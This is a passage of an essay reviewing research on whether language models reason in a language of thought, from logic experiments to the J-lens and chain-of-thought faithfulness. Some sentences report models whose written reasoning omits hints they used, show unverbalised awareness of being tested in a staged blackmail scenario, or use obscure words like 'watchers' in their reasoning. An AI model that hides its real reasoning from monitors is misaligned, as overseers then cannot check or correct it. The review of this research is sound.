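| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
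| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Bayesian program | 99.4% | 88.1% |

In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling each group. A model can invent a plausible explanation for almost anything it does, so Loo and colleagues converted the stated rules into code and checked whether the code produced the same labels as GPT-4. For rules without quantifiers, the labels matched for 96.3% of objects, which suggests that the stated rules and GPT-4's labels had a common source.

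GPT-4's rules were often long-winded. For "circle and not blue" it gave "green or yellow circle", which was correct because those were the only other colours. For "one of the smallest" it gave "large, or medium triangle, or small rectangle or triangle", which fitted only 35% of the labels it had seen. By the end, its rule was equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the rules without quantifiers, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian program. It never found an equivalent rule for any of those with quantifiers.

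In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues compared models with people object by object. They first tuned Gemma-7B on some of the human answers, since earlier researchers had also fitted the Bayesian program to human data. On new lists of objects, the tuned model explained 84.8% of the variance in people's answers, more than the Bayesian program did, and it tended to make mistakes where people did. A version tuned on the correct answers was right more often but explained only 57.6% of the variance, so the close fit didn't come just from learning the rules. The match had exceptions. For example, people learned the rule "same color as another object", but the tuned model did not.

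The tuned model might have memorised a trick for each rule, so the fourth experiment left 20 of the rules out of the tuning. On those rules, the model fitted people's responses about as well as a version tuned on all 112. But tuning didn't help with two other rules, about majority and minority colours, which shared no logical parts with the rest. Both results are what one would expect of a learner that recombines parts, though some of the recombinations may have been easy. For example, Loo and colleagues suggest that tuning on "not (circle xor blue)" could help with the unseen rule "circle xor (not blue)", but these two rules pick out exactly the same objects ("xor" means one or the other but not both).

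Loo and colleagues conclude that neural networks should be taken seriously as models of human logical thought. They doubt that the language models merely implement the Bayesian program, because the models fit people better and produce different rules. But they can't tell whether the "or" in GPT-4's "large or blue" is the OR of logic or only something close to it. The difference between the models and the Bayesian program might also lie in how the models search for rules.

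Loo and colleagues add that if having logical concepts is part of having a language of thought, some language models meet that criterion. This is a reasonable claim about one criterion, but it doesn't establish that the models' inferences are driven by logical form. Loo and colleagues say they were testing whether models can form logically structured thoughts, not whether models reason correctly from them.

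### New combinations of familiar parts

A rule that depends only on form should work for any combination of parts, including new ones. In 2020, Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen tested networks for this by training them to translate English sentences into logical formulas. Some words appeared in only one position in the training sentences, so that "hedgehog" might always be a subject, and in other positions in the test sentences. The networks did very well on familiar kinds of sentence and much worse on the new combinations.

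Millière and Buckner report that in later work, standard transformers were nearly perfect at putting a known word into a familiar structure but failed almost completely when the structure itself was new, for example when phrases nested more deeply than they had in training. The tests were partly responsible, because certain structures happened to occur only at certain positions in the training sentences, and the networks relied on position rather than structure. When researchers removed these coincidences without changing what the sentences meant, transformers did much better.

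In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, each with its own rules. It matched human accuracy on new languages and made similar mistakes. Critics found that it still failed on slight variations, such as repeating something more times than it had in training.

Recent results are still mixed. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) used sentences built with Chomsky's transformational grammar and found that fine-tuned models had only a limited ability to combine what they had learned. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) suggests that training may be part of the cause, because it usually rewards a model for each correct token rather than for getting the whole answer right.

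*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports a steeper failure on web tasks made of familiar components. As the number of components rose from three to eight, the success rate fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. If each component failed independently at the rate implied by the three-component tasks, the models would still succeed on about 65% and 92% of the eight-component tasks. The extra chances to fail therefore explain only part of the drop. Each component was also harder when there were more of them, possibly only because the page was longer. With the paper's remedy, the rates rose to 61% and 88%, close to what independent failures would give. Both models are small by the standards of late 2026, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

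McCoy and colleagues explain that a network can have compositional representations without generalising compositionally, so these failures need not contradict the evidence that models build sentences from reusable parts. They tested their formula on pairs of word and role that they had withheld from it, but many of those pairs had probably appeared in the language models' training data. The formula's success therefore shows that the models' codes follow a regular pattern, but not that a model can extend the pattern to a combination that is new to it.

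A network can be able to represent a sentence's structure and still get the sentence wrong. Suppose it has one vector for "hedgehog", one for the subject role and one for the object role, and multiplies word vectors by role vectors as Smolensky proposed. It can then represent a hedgehog as an object, but an earlier step has to decide which role each word fills. If "hedgehog" was always a subject in training, that step may have learned to treat the word as a sign of the subject role. Given "The baby liked the hedgehog", the network would then produce a well-formed code for the wrong sentence, with the hedgehog as subject. It could also produce the right code and fail later, if it had never learned to write "hedgehog" as an object in its output.

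Better internal structure seems to help networks generalize. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) introduces a measure of how well a network's vectors preserve the operations that combine phrases. In small transformers, this measure predicts how well the network handles new combinations.

### When the conclusion sounds true

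If a model judged arguments purely by their form, it wouldn't matter whether their conclusions were true. For example, "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; so some dogs are cats" has a false conclusion, but it follows from the premises, assuming that there are any canines. "No dogs are cats; no canines are cats; so some dogs are canines" has a true conclusion that doesn't follow. People often accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, which is called a content effect. Psychologists have known about this since at least 1983, when Jonathan Evans and colleagues studied such cases.

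Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on a set of 1,280 syllogisms. When Qwen2.5-32B answered straight away, it recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It recognised 98% of the invalid arguments with a false conclusion, but only 68% of those with a true one. The average of the two gaps is the size of the content effect:

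½ × [(1.00 − 0.61) + (0.98 − 0.68)] ≈ 0.35

A score of 0 would mean that plausibility made no difference, and a score of 1 that it decided every answer. Qwen3-14B scored 0.213, but only 0.014 when it wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen2.5-32B also did much better when it wrote out its reasoning, scoring 0.096. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) also found that plausibility significantly biased most of the models it tested.

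Bertolazzi and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. To find a direction for validity, they averaged a model's activation vectors for the arguments it labeled valid and subtracted the average for those it labeled invalid. They found a direction for plausibility in the same way, from statements the model labeled true or false. The two directions were quite similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The directions for two other tasks with two possible answers were nearly perpendicular to the validity direction, so the similarity wasn't just a result of both tasks having two answers. Adding the plausibility direction could change a model's answer from invalid to valid. Models in which the two directions were more similar also had larger content effects.

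So these models partly confuse whether a conclusion follows with whether it is true, but the confusion may come late. Bertolazzi and colleagues took their vectors from the last token before the verdict, and the edits worked in late layers but hardly at all in early ones. A model might work out an argument by its form, and the plausibility of the conclusion might then affect its answer. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that supports this possibility. The study found a group of components in language models that solves syllogisms regardless of content, and that world knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override them.

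Loo and colleagues point out that people, too, may make errors of this kind because other processes interfere and not because they lack logical competence. Models and people also tend to have trouble with the same problems. Millière and Buckner report that models are least confident on the problems that take people longest. Gottlieb and colleagues would need more than content effects to show that models only associate, because the same evidence would show that people only associate. For syllogisms, the better-supported view is that models have something like a formal procedure but don't always follow it.

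## Are a model's unspoken concepts tied to words?

A language model asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has must identify the animal as a spider and then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents this middle step along a direction in its activation vectors tied to the word "spider". When they swapped that direction for the one tied to "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. If models regularly take unspoken steps in this way, the words could be the constituents of a language of thought.

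### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works well only if a middle layer encodes words as the last layer does, and earlier layers often don't. Gurnee and colleagues corrected for the difference with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculated how a tiny change to the vector at one position would change the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones. They averaged the results over positions and over 1,000 short texts:

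J = E[ ∂*h*(final, *t′*) / ∂*h*(layer, *t*) ], for all *t′* ≥ *t*

Here E stands for the average, *t* is the position of the change, and *t′* is a position where it might have an effect. The result is a matrix, J, that translates the layer's code into the final layer's code. The score of a token is then

score = *u* · norm(J*h*)

where *h* is the middle-layer vector, *u* is the token's list of numbers in the scoring step, and norm is the rescaling that the model always does before scoring. The logit lens is the same formula without J.

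Suppose that vectors have only two numbers and that *u* for "spider" is (0, 1). The logit lens gives the middle-layer vector (3, 0) a score of 0 for "spider". But if later layers usually move the first number to the second position, J turns (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score becomes 3 (ignoring the rescaling).

A vector might favour "spider" in one text for some local reason. Averaging across texts leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model output the word, now or later. Anthropic published three outside reviews of the work in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, thinks most of the J-lens's advantage comes from including words the model might output later. For example, when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it immediately retrieves information about basketball,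 although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

The J-lens gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of Claude's layers, and in the last few it just predicts the next token. In the layers between, it gives words for what the model seems to be working on. As instructed, Claude silently worked out 3² − 2 while copying out a sentence about a painting, and the lens's top words included "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

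Each token has its own J-lens direction at each layer. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the vectors that one can build from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activation vectors at any layer. Typically, about 25 directions are active at once, but many of them are for related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read so far were present in the J-space at any point, and only one or two in any single layer.

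### One word, many questions

In the best-known experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude prompts such as "the capital of France is" and swapped the amounts of the France and China directions in its vectors, leaving everything else unchanged. The same edit made Claude give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that Claude also gave the yuan as the currency.

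This is the kind of evidence needed to show inferential promiscuity, since one inner state serves several inferences. But France is one of the cases where the swap works best. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when the experimenters doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with numbers. Claude may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the directions for single number words.

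The swaps worked better on questions with an unspoken middle step, like the one about the spider. On 50 such questions, they succeeded 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answers. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "spider" contains a little of the direction for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

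A tool that searches for directions tied to words is bound to find some. To see whether these directions have a special role, the experimenters also found vectors for concepts without using the J-lens, by averaging Claude's activity over prompts about each concept. They then split each vector into its J-space part and the rest. The J-space part was small, typically 6–7% of the variance in one experiment and 10–15% in another. But it had most of the effect:

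| What the experimenters swapped | Naming an item the model had thought of | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the separate vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column of figures shows how often the new item reached the model's top five answers, and the second shows how often the new answer came first. Judging by the last row, even when the rest of the vector had an effect, it seems to have worked mostly by changing the J-space in later layers.

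Nanda found the evidence for some working memory of this kind overwhelming and reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, agree that some representations are privileged but are not yet convinced that these form a single system. They point out that the J-lens selects directions by their influence on future words, so it would tend to find influential directions even if they had little else in common.

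### What the model can do without them

To suppress the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position across a range of layers. They spared the directions for words the model was about to say, so that they would damage its thinking rather than its speech. Claude still wrote fluently. Its scores hardly changed on multiple-choice questions, judging whether a text was positive or negative, and finding answers in a passage. Its score on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero when they removed the directions over the widest range of layers. Its translations, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

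A model can use the same piece of knowledge through the J-space for one task and outside it for another. Claude read a passage in Spanish while the experimenters swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its vectors. When asked to name the language, it said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so something other than the inner word "Spanish" was keeping its output in that language.

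Experiments on line length gave a similar result. Claude can break lines at the right width without any number words appearing in its J-space. When it had to say how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where Claude put the breaks when it was only breaking lines.

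So a model can encode information and use it without representing it as a word. This counts against the idea that all of a model's processing is in words. It's less of a problem for the language of thought hypothesis, because Fodor never claimed that every mental process operates on inner sentences.

### A vocabulary without a grammar?

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the J-lens treats the model's thoughts as an unordered collection of concepts, so it can't show who did what to whom. In their instructions for an AI system that uses the lens, they warn it to treat the output as "a bag of ideas, not a sentence". They think it plausible that the model also assigns roles to these concepts or combines them into relations, but they didn't test this on sentences like "cats chase dogs".

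Some experiments suggest that the model represents more than the list. In one, Claude read a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, then had to name either the country it described or a different one. Removing the France direction from the earlier layers of the band where the J-lens works hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made Claude about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name a different country. The model apparently needs the concept of France to avoid naming it, so something other than that concept must represent the instruction to avoid it.

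Arithmetic comes closest to showing roles. As Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order in successive layers. Replacing 21 with 63 made the model answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Replacing 42 with 63 made it answer 70, which is 63 + 7. The effect of 63 therefore depended on which step's result it replaced. The model also had a direction for "doubled", and swapping it for "tripled" made the answer 70, which here is 21 × 3 + 7.

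This looks like a function applied to an argument, where changing either one changes the result as it should. But this is only one calculation, and the order of the layers may determine how each number is used, without the model assigning it a role. A number that appears in an early layer still gets doubled, while one that appears later only goes through the final addition. Layer order wouldn't help with "John loves Mary", where the model may have to represent both people at once. Part of the calculation also took place outside the J-space, since swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect on the answer.

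The grammar could be in the 90% of the activity outside the J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break Claude's vectors into features, the features outside the J-space were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as the section headings in a document. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-OSS has codes for grammatical roles, but they studied a different model and looked at whole activation vectors. If Claude has similar codes, it might keep its concepts in the J-space and their roles elsewhere. The concepts and roles would still have to interact to amount to a language of thought, and neither team tested whether they do.

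Butlin and colleagues also raise the possibility that the model's real concepts are finer than its tokens. It might have separate representations for a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, and the J-lens might show both as "dog". The J-space would then already contain the structure, but the J-lens would hide it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's old objection would still apply, though, unless the two representations shared a part that means "dog".

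Dehaene and Naccache are more optimistic about symbols. They helped develop global workspace theory, which gave the work its title. In that theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised systems at once. They also believe that humans evolved a "quasi-symbolic language of thought", in which neurons that vary continuously behave like all-or-none symbols. They note that activity in the J-space is spiky, with a few words scoring very high and most close to zero, as one would expect of a continuous system imitating discrete symbols.

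A separate experiment supports the claim that the model's concepts are discrete. The experimenters put blends of two country names into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's vectors followed the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the layers, they were usually close to one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them. This measurement didn't use the J-lens, so the discreteness is probably not just a product of that tool. But Dehaene and Naccache attribute to humans both discrete symbols and the ability to combine them into complex structures, and a system can have the symbols without that ability, as a dictionary does.

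### Concepts longer than a token

The J-lens has one direction per token, so it can find only concepts that have a single-token name. When Claude thinks about photosynthesis, the J-lens can show at most "phot". Blackmail shows up as "black", which could mislead anyone who didn't know the context.

Gurnee and colleagues built a second tool, the template lens, to get around this. They chose about 12,700 common words and had Claude write passages that each lead up to one of them. For each word, they averaged the vectors just before it would appear and removed what that average shared with those of other words. The result was the word's template. The template lens finds "photosynthesis" and "blackmail" whole. Researchers can also use it to edit concepts. When they replaced Tchaikovsky with Beethoven, Claude said that the composer of *Swan Lake* was German. The J-lens became much less reliable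 as names took up more tokens, but the template lens did about equally well at every length.

Claude's unspoken concepts are not tied to single tokens, though these concepts all still have names. The J-lens would miss a concept with no short name, or return several loosely related words for it. Nanda expects some mismatch between tokens and concepts even for numbers, since many models split "22" into two tokens but probably have a single representation of twenty-two.

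A third tool, the oracle lens, produces phrases. Given a vector from a story in which an AI system could blackmail an executive, it produced "expose his affair and" and "blackmail him by revealing". These have verbs and objects, so they look more like thoughts than a list of words does. But a trained model generates the phrases, and the method matches each whole phrase to a single direction. The examples don't show that the direction has one part for exposing and another for the affair. It might be like the lantern that signals the British approach, which can be read as a sentence but doesn't have a sentence's parts.

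### Whose words are they?

Many of the words the J-lens finds are English, even when the conversation is in another language. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Claude answered 大 ("big"), and the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in its middle layers along with the Chinese answer. When the experimenters swapped these for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The word "Chinese" also appeared, perhaps marking which language to answer in. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that Claude "thinks in English" in some sense.

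Nanda is more cautious. The directions for "big" and 大 probably overlap a good deal, so moving a vector along one also moves it along the other. English words may also rank highest partly because they are more common and their scores vary more. A concept that belongs to no particular language could then usually get an English label.

Some other findings fit that explanation. One feature in Claude is active in passages about numerical limits, and its top words include "limit" and the fragment "lím". Another component responds to the word for water in several languages together with common French words, and makes the model more likely to output "eau". It seems to take a concept and a language as separate inputs and produce the word for that concept in that language. Nanda found preliminary evidence that Qwen has directions for Chinese characters meaning "what does this mean", and that these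 directions affect how the model handles ambiguous sentences.

Even a very mixed vocabulary would be hard to interpret. Suppose that, on English input, about half of a model's inner words were English and more than a third were Chinese. The Chinese words couldn't simply be repeated from the input, but they also wouldn't show that the model was thinking in Chinese more than a third of the time. A concept shared by both languages could be labeled with either language's word, depending on which word's direction was closer. Distinguishing a shared concept from a word of one language requires further tests of the model's latent language.

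### Translating a state into sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, turn activation vectors into full descriptions. One model writes a description of a vector, and a second model tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the description must preserve much of the original vector's information.

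The autoencoder's descriptions can express relations that a list of words can't. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that the descriptions can also include things that aren't in the vector, because the two models train together and the second can adapt to errors the first introduces. In one case, someone wrote to Claude in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude replied in Russian. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, Claude represented the user as Russian before the word "vodka". The J-lens found nothing specifically Russian that early. The J-lens may have missed a real representation, or the autoencoder may have described one that wasn't there. The comparison can't show which, because it treated the autoencoder's findings as correct.

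Even an accurate English description of a vector wouldn't show that the vector itself was in English. A person can describe a photograph or a chess position in English, but the grammar comes from the person. An autoencoder trained to write in Turkish would presumably describe the same vectors in Turkish, and that wouldn't show that the model thinks in Turkish.

A vector that can be translated into a sentence isn't necessarily built like one. Suppose an autoencoder describes a vector as "the dog is chasing the cat". To show that the vector is built like a sentence, researchers would have to find the part that represents the dog and replace it with the part that represents a fox in another sentence's vector. The model should then behave as if a fox were chasing the cat, and the same replacement should work when the dog is being chased.

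## Is the reasoning a model writes out its language of thought?

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and this text has the grammar that is hard to find in their activation vectors. For example, "21 is odd, so it isn't divisible by 2" has subjects, predicates, a negation and an inference that anyone can read. If a model uses such text to think, it has a language of thought in a fairly literal sense. But a model can also write good sentences without using them to reach its answer.

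### Natural language as a medium of thought

Vygotsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget both noticed that small children talk to themselves when nobody is listening. According to Buckner, in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, Piaget saw this as an immature attempt at conversation, which children outgrow. Vygotsky thought it helped them solve problems and gradually turned into whispering and then into silent inner speech. For instance, a child learning to tie shoelaces may recite a rhyme about rabbit ears that keeps the steps in order. Some experiments on adults support Vygotsky. People who have to repeat irrelevant sentences in their heads get worse at finding their bearings when they must combine the shape of a space with its other features.

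Daniel Dennett went further in 1996, when he speculated that a mind with language may be so different from one without it that we shouldn't call both of them minds. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, argues that language models support this conjecture. Other AI systems could play Go or recognise faces very well, but only systems trained on a great deal of text could reason about people, objects and numbers together. Rothschild thinks this is because language compresses information. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes up about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes up about 12 million, even at low quality. A system that predicts how the video continues has to deal with the thief's coat and everything else in view. Rothschild accepts that a video system with no training on language could refute the claim by learning to reason well about causes and people.

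This is a good argument that text is useful to learn from. It doesn't establish that a trained model thinks in text, since a network could learn from compressed descriptions and convert them into another format. Rothschild also considers language models proof that a system can learn to reason with natural language without already having a language of thought, which Fodor had denied. That seems right, but the model may acquire an inner language during training, and the experiments on GPT-OSS suggest that it acquires something like one.

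Buckner thinks language models are poor models of a whole mind but could supply the inner speech of a larger system that also has perception, memory and goals. In Inner Monologue, a robot system from Google, one component describes the scene in English, another reports whether the last action worked, and a language model reads these reports and writes the next step. When a block was too heavy to lift, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Another system, Tree of Thoughts, has a model write several possible steps, evaluate them and continue from the best. It solved 74% of puzzles that required making 24 from four given numbers, while GPT-4 alone solved 7.3%. English is a medium of thought in these systems by design, because it carries information from one component to the next, but this doesn't show what happens inside each component.

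### Thinking without language

The cognitive scientist Evelina Fedorenko argues that people don't need language to think. She told Nautilus that some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do maths, find their way around and solve sudoku puzzles. Brain scans show that the areas people use to understand and produce language are inactive when they solve a maths problem or work out what someone else believes. Some people also report having no inner speech.

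Fedorenko's evidence counts against the view that people think in natural language, but not against Fodor's view. She thinks the probabilistic language of thought is the best current guess about the form of thoughts, but complains that the phrase "language of thought" has led people to confuse language with thinking.

Her evidence is harder to apply to a system trained on text. Most adults with aphasia grew up with language, so their abilities show that people can think after losing it, but not that they could have learned to think without it. Rothschild claims only that language makes some inferences much easier, and considers this compatible with Fedorenko's findings. Unlike these patients, a model trained only on text has no experience of seeing and moving to draw on. So we can't infer from the patients that a model could think without words, but its having learned from words doesn't show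 that it needs them to think either. Fedorenko says that in her recent work with Andrea de Varda, Pengrui Han and Jacob Andreas, capable models seem to develop separate components for language and for different kinds of thought, much as the brain does.

### How the text serves as working memory

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use a formula to describe how each written token becomes part of the model's next input:

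S(*k* + 1) = S(*k*) ⊕ M(S(*k*))

S(0) is the user's question, M is the model, and ⊕ attaches the token it returns to the end of the text. Levy and colleagues compare the model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who forgets all the work every ten seconds and can add only one word before forgetting again. This person would have to write down intermediate results.

When a model writes a new token, it can draw on the vectors at earlier positions as well as the text, and these vectors may hold results that no word states. But in an ordinary transformer, information in the vectors only moves up through the layers. If a model has 100 layers and a result appears at layer 60, only 40 layers remain to use it, however long the text is. The model can get the result back to the first layer only by writing a token that depends on it. It therefore has to use the text to solve any problem that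 takes more consecutive steps than its layers allow.

The text can be essential to a computation without explaining it. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program gets each number from the earlier ones:

42 = (1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1)

The program needs the earlier numbers, but nobody could tell from the list alone that it had multiplied anything. Another program could add 10 to each number before writing it down and subtract 10 after reading it. Its list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would work just as well but would mislead anyone who assumed those were the numbers it calculated with.

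Levy and colleagues conclude that researchers should decode the reasoning text instead of reading it as English. If a model used English words as a private code, the code could still be a language of thought, but the model wouldn't be thinking in English. Real models show small signs of this. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research found words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than expected in the reasoning of OpenAI's models, often with meanings that were hard to work out.

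### Does the answer depend on the text?

One way to test this is to cut a model's reasoning short and make it answer immediately. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, stopping three versions of DeepSeek-R1 at various points as they reasoned about maths problems in 11 languages. With no reasoning text, the models already answered about 20% of school maths problems correctly in English, French and Chinese.

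Liu and colleagues wanted to give credit only for answers that the model couldn't have copied from its own text. Let *a* be the share of problems it gets right at a given cut, and *g* the share of those correct answers that already appear in the text. Their score is the average of

*a* × (1 − *g*)

over all the cuts. If the model gets half the problems right at some cut, and a quarter of those answers are already in the text, that cut contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. The smallest model scored 0.38 for school maths in English and 0.08 in Swahili. For problems from a difficult American competition, the AIME, its score in English was only 0.03.

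They conclude from the school problems that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer that the model has already computed. This conclusion is too strong, because the models still got about four fifths of those problems wrong without text. The score also gives credit when the text contains every step but the last. A high score was impossible on the competition problems, since the model's average accuracy across the cuts was only 10%.

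In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the text with the activation vectors of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120b. They trained probes to predict the final answer from the vectors, and asked another model to judge from the text alone whether the reasoning had reached an answer. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often identify the answer near the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the two methods gained accuracy at more similar rates as the reasoning went on. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its vectors even on hard questions.

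When the reasoning was stopped once the probe was confident, the models used up to 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on easy questions was therefore unnecessary. But some of the written reasoning tracked changes inside the model, because backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot.

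A more direct test is to put a mistake in the text. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that Google's Gemma-2-9B had solved, altered one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. It then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. Because they had changed numbers in the school maths but inserted false statements in the other tests, they also swapped the kinds of mistake. False statements in school maths led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, while changed numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task therefore mattered much more than the kind of mistake. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments on Claude models in which the influence of the text also varied substantially by task.

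Jia and Mu say that if a model recovers from an inserted mistake, the text didn't determine its answer. But a model that writes "wait, the problem says 3, not 7" has used the text, including the part it rejects. A wrong answer doesn't always show that the model was reasoning in the text, either. Among the MMLU subjects, the mistakes did the most damage in "global facts", at 53.7%, although such questions involve little reasoning. Some of the inserted statements confidently gave a wrong answer, and a model that is unsure of a fact may just accept them. The arithmetic results are more convincing, because changing a number in the middle of a calculation shouldn't matter unless later steps use it.

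All three experiments suggest that models rely more on the text when problems are harder, as one would expect if they write when a problem takes more steps than their layers can perform. Models seem to compute in written language on hard problems, while the text they write on easy ones is closer to a commentary.

### What the text leaves out

A model's answer can depend on its written reasoning even when that reasoning leaves out other things that affect the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this dependence "necessity" and distinguishes it from "completeness", which requires the written reasoning to capture all the relevant information from the prompt.

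Researchers often test completeness by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models disclosed using a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and another in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 models. In the second study, a model's training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, which fits the results on easy and hard problems.

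Some researchers look inside the model for causes that its written reasoning leaves out. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that five models used both when they answered directly and when they reasoned in writing. Removing some of these concepts made the answer less probable, yet the written reasoning didn't always mention them. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a staged scenario that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail. The written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test. But according to The Decoder, a natural language autoencoder described the model's vectors with phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Such descriptions can be wrong, so a single example is weak evidence.

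Such omissions matter a great deal to anyone who reads the text to check what a model is doing. They matter less to whether the text is the model's language of thought, since a person can reason in words and still be influenced by something they never put into words. But they do show that not all of a model's thinking takes place in its written reasoning.

### Making a model reason in Hebrew

If the written reasoning were only a commentary, its language should make little difference to the answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested this with 15 languages. They asked open-ended questions in English and started the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into one of these languages. The model usually continued in that language, and they then made it give its final answer in English.

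For each question, they collected 15 answers and counted how many were really different. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, an average of about 4.3 of the 15 were different. The average rose to 5.4 for the other languages and 6.2 for Hebrew. Average quality fell only slightly, from 96.8 out of 100 in English to 95.8 in the other languages. Across four models, switching from English increased the share of distinct answers by 5.3 to 7.7 percentage points.

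So the language of the text affects what the model writes afterwards. Xu and Zhang partly motivate the experiment with the Sapir–Whorf hypothesis, which holds that a language shapes how its speakers think. A more ordinary explanation is that the model was trained on less reasoning in Hebrew, so its reasoning varies more from one attempt to the next. The high quality of the answers is some evidence against this, but doesn't rule it out.

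Xu and Zhang also found that the model's vectors fall into separate regions depending on the language it reasons in, and that its answers varied more when it reasoned in languages further from English. The separation is unsurprising, because they averaged the vectors over all the tokens of the reasoning, and a vector at a Hebrew word presumably contains information about that word. So the separation doesn't show that the model has different concepts in each language.

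"Language of thought" in their title means the natural language of the written reasoning. *On the Language of Thoughts in Large Language Models* uses almost the same phrase to name a prompting technique that has a model reorder and reword the relevant information. Neither use has much to do with Fodor's hypothesis.

### Reasoning in vectors

A model trained with a method called Coconut feeds its vector back in as the next input at each step of its reasoning, instead of choosing a token. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), the hope is that a vector can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one.

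Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of GPT-2, a small early model, to reason with Coconut and a similar method called CODI. They then removed the reasoning vectors to see whether the models still answered correctly. The tasks were school arithmetic and following connections through a network of concepts.

| Method | Arithmetic | Without the vectors | Following connections | Without the vectors |
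|---|---|---|---|---|
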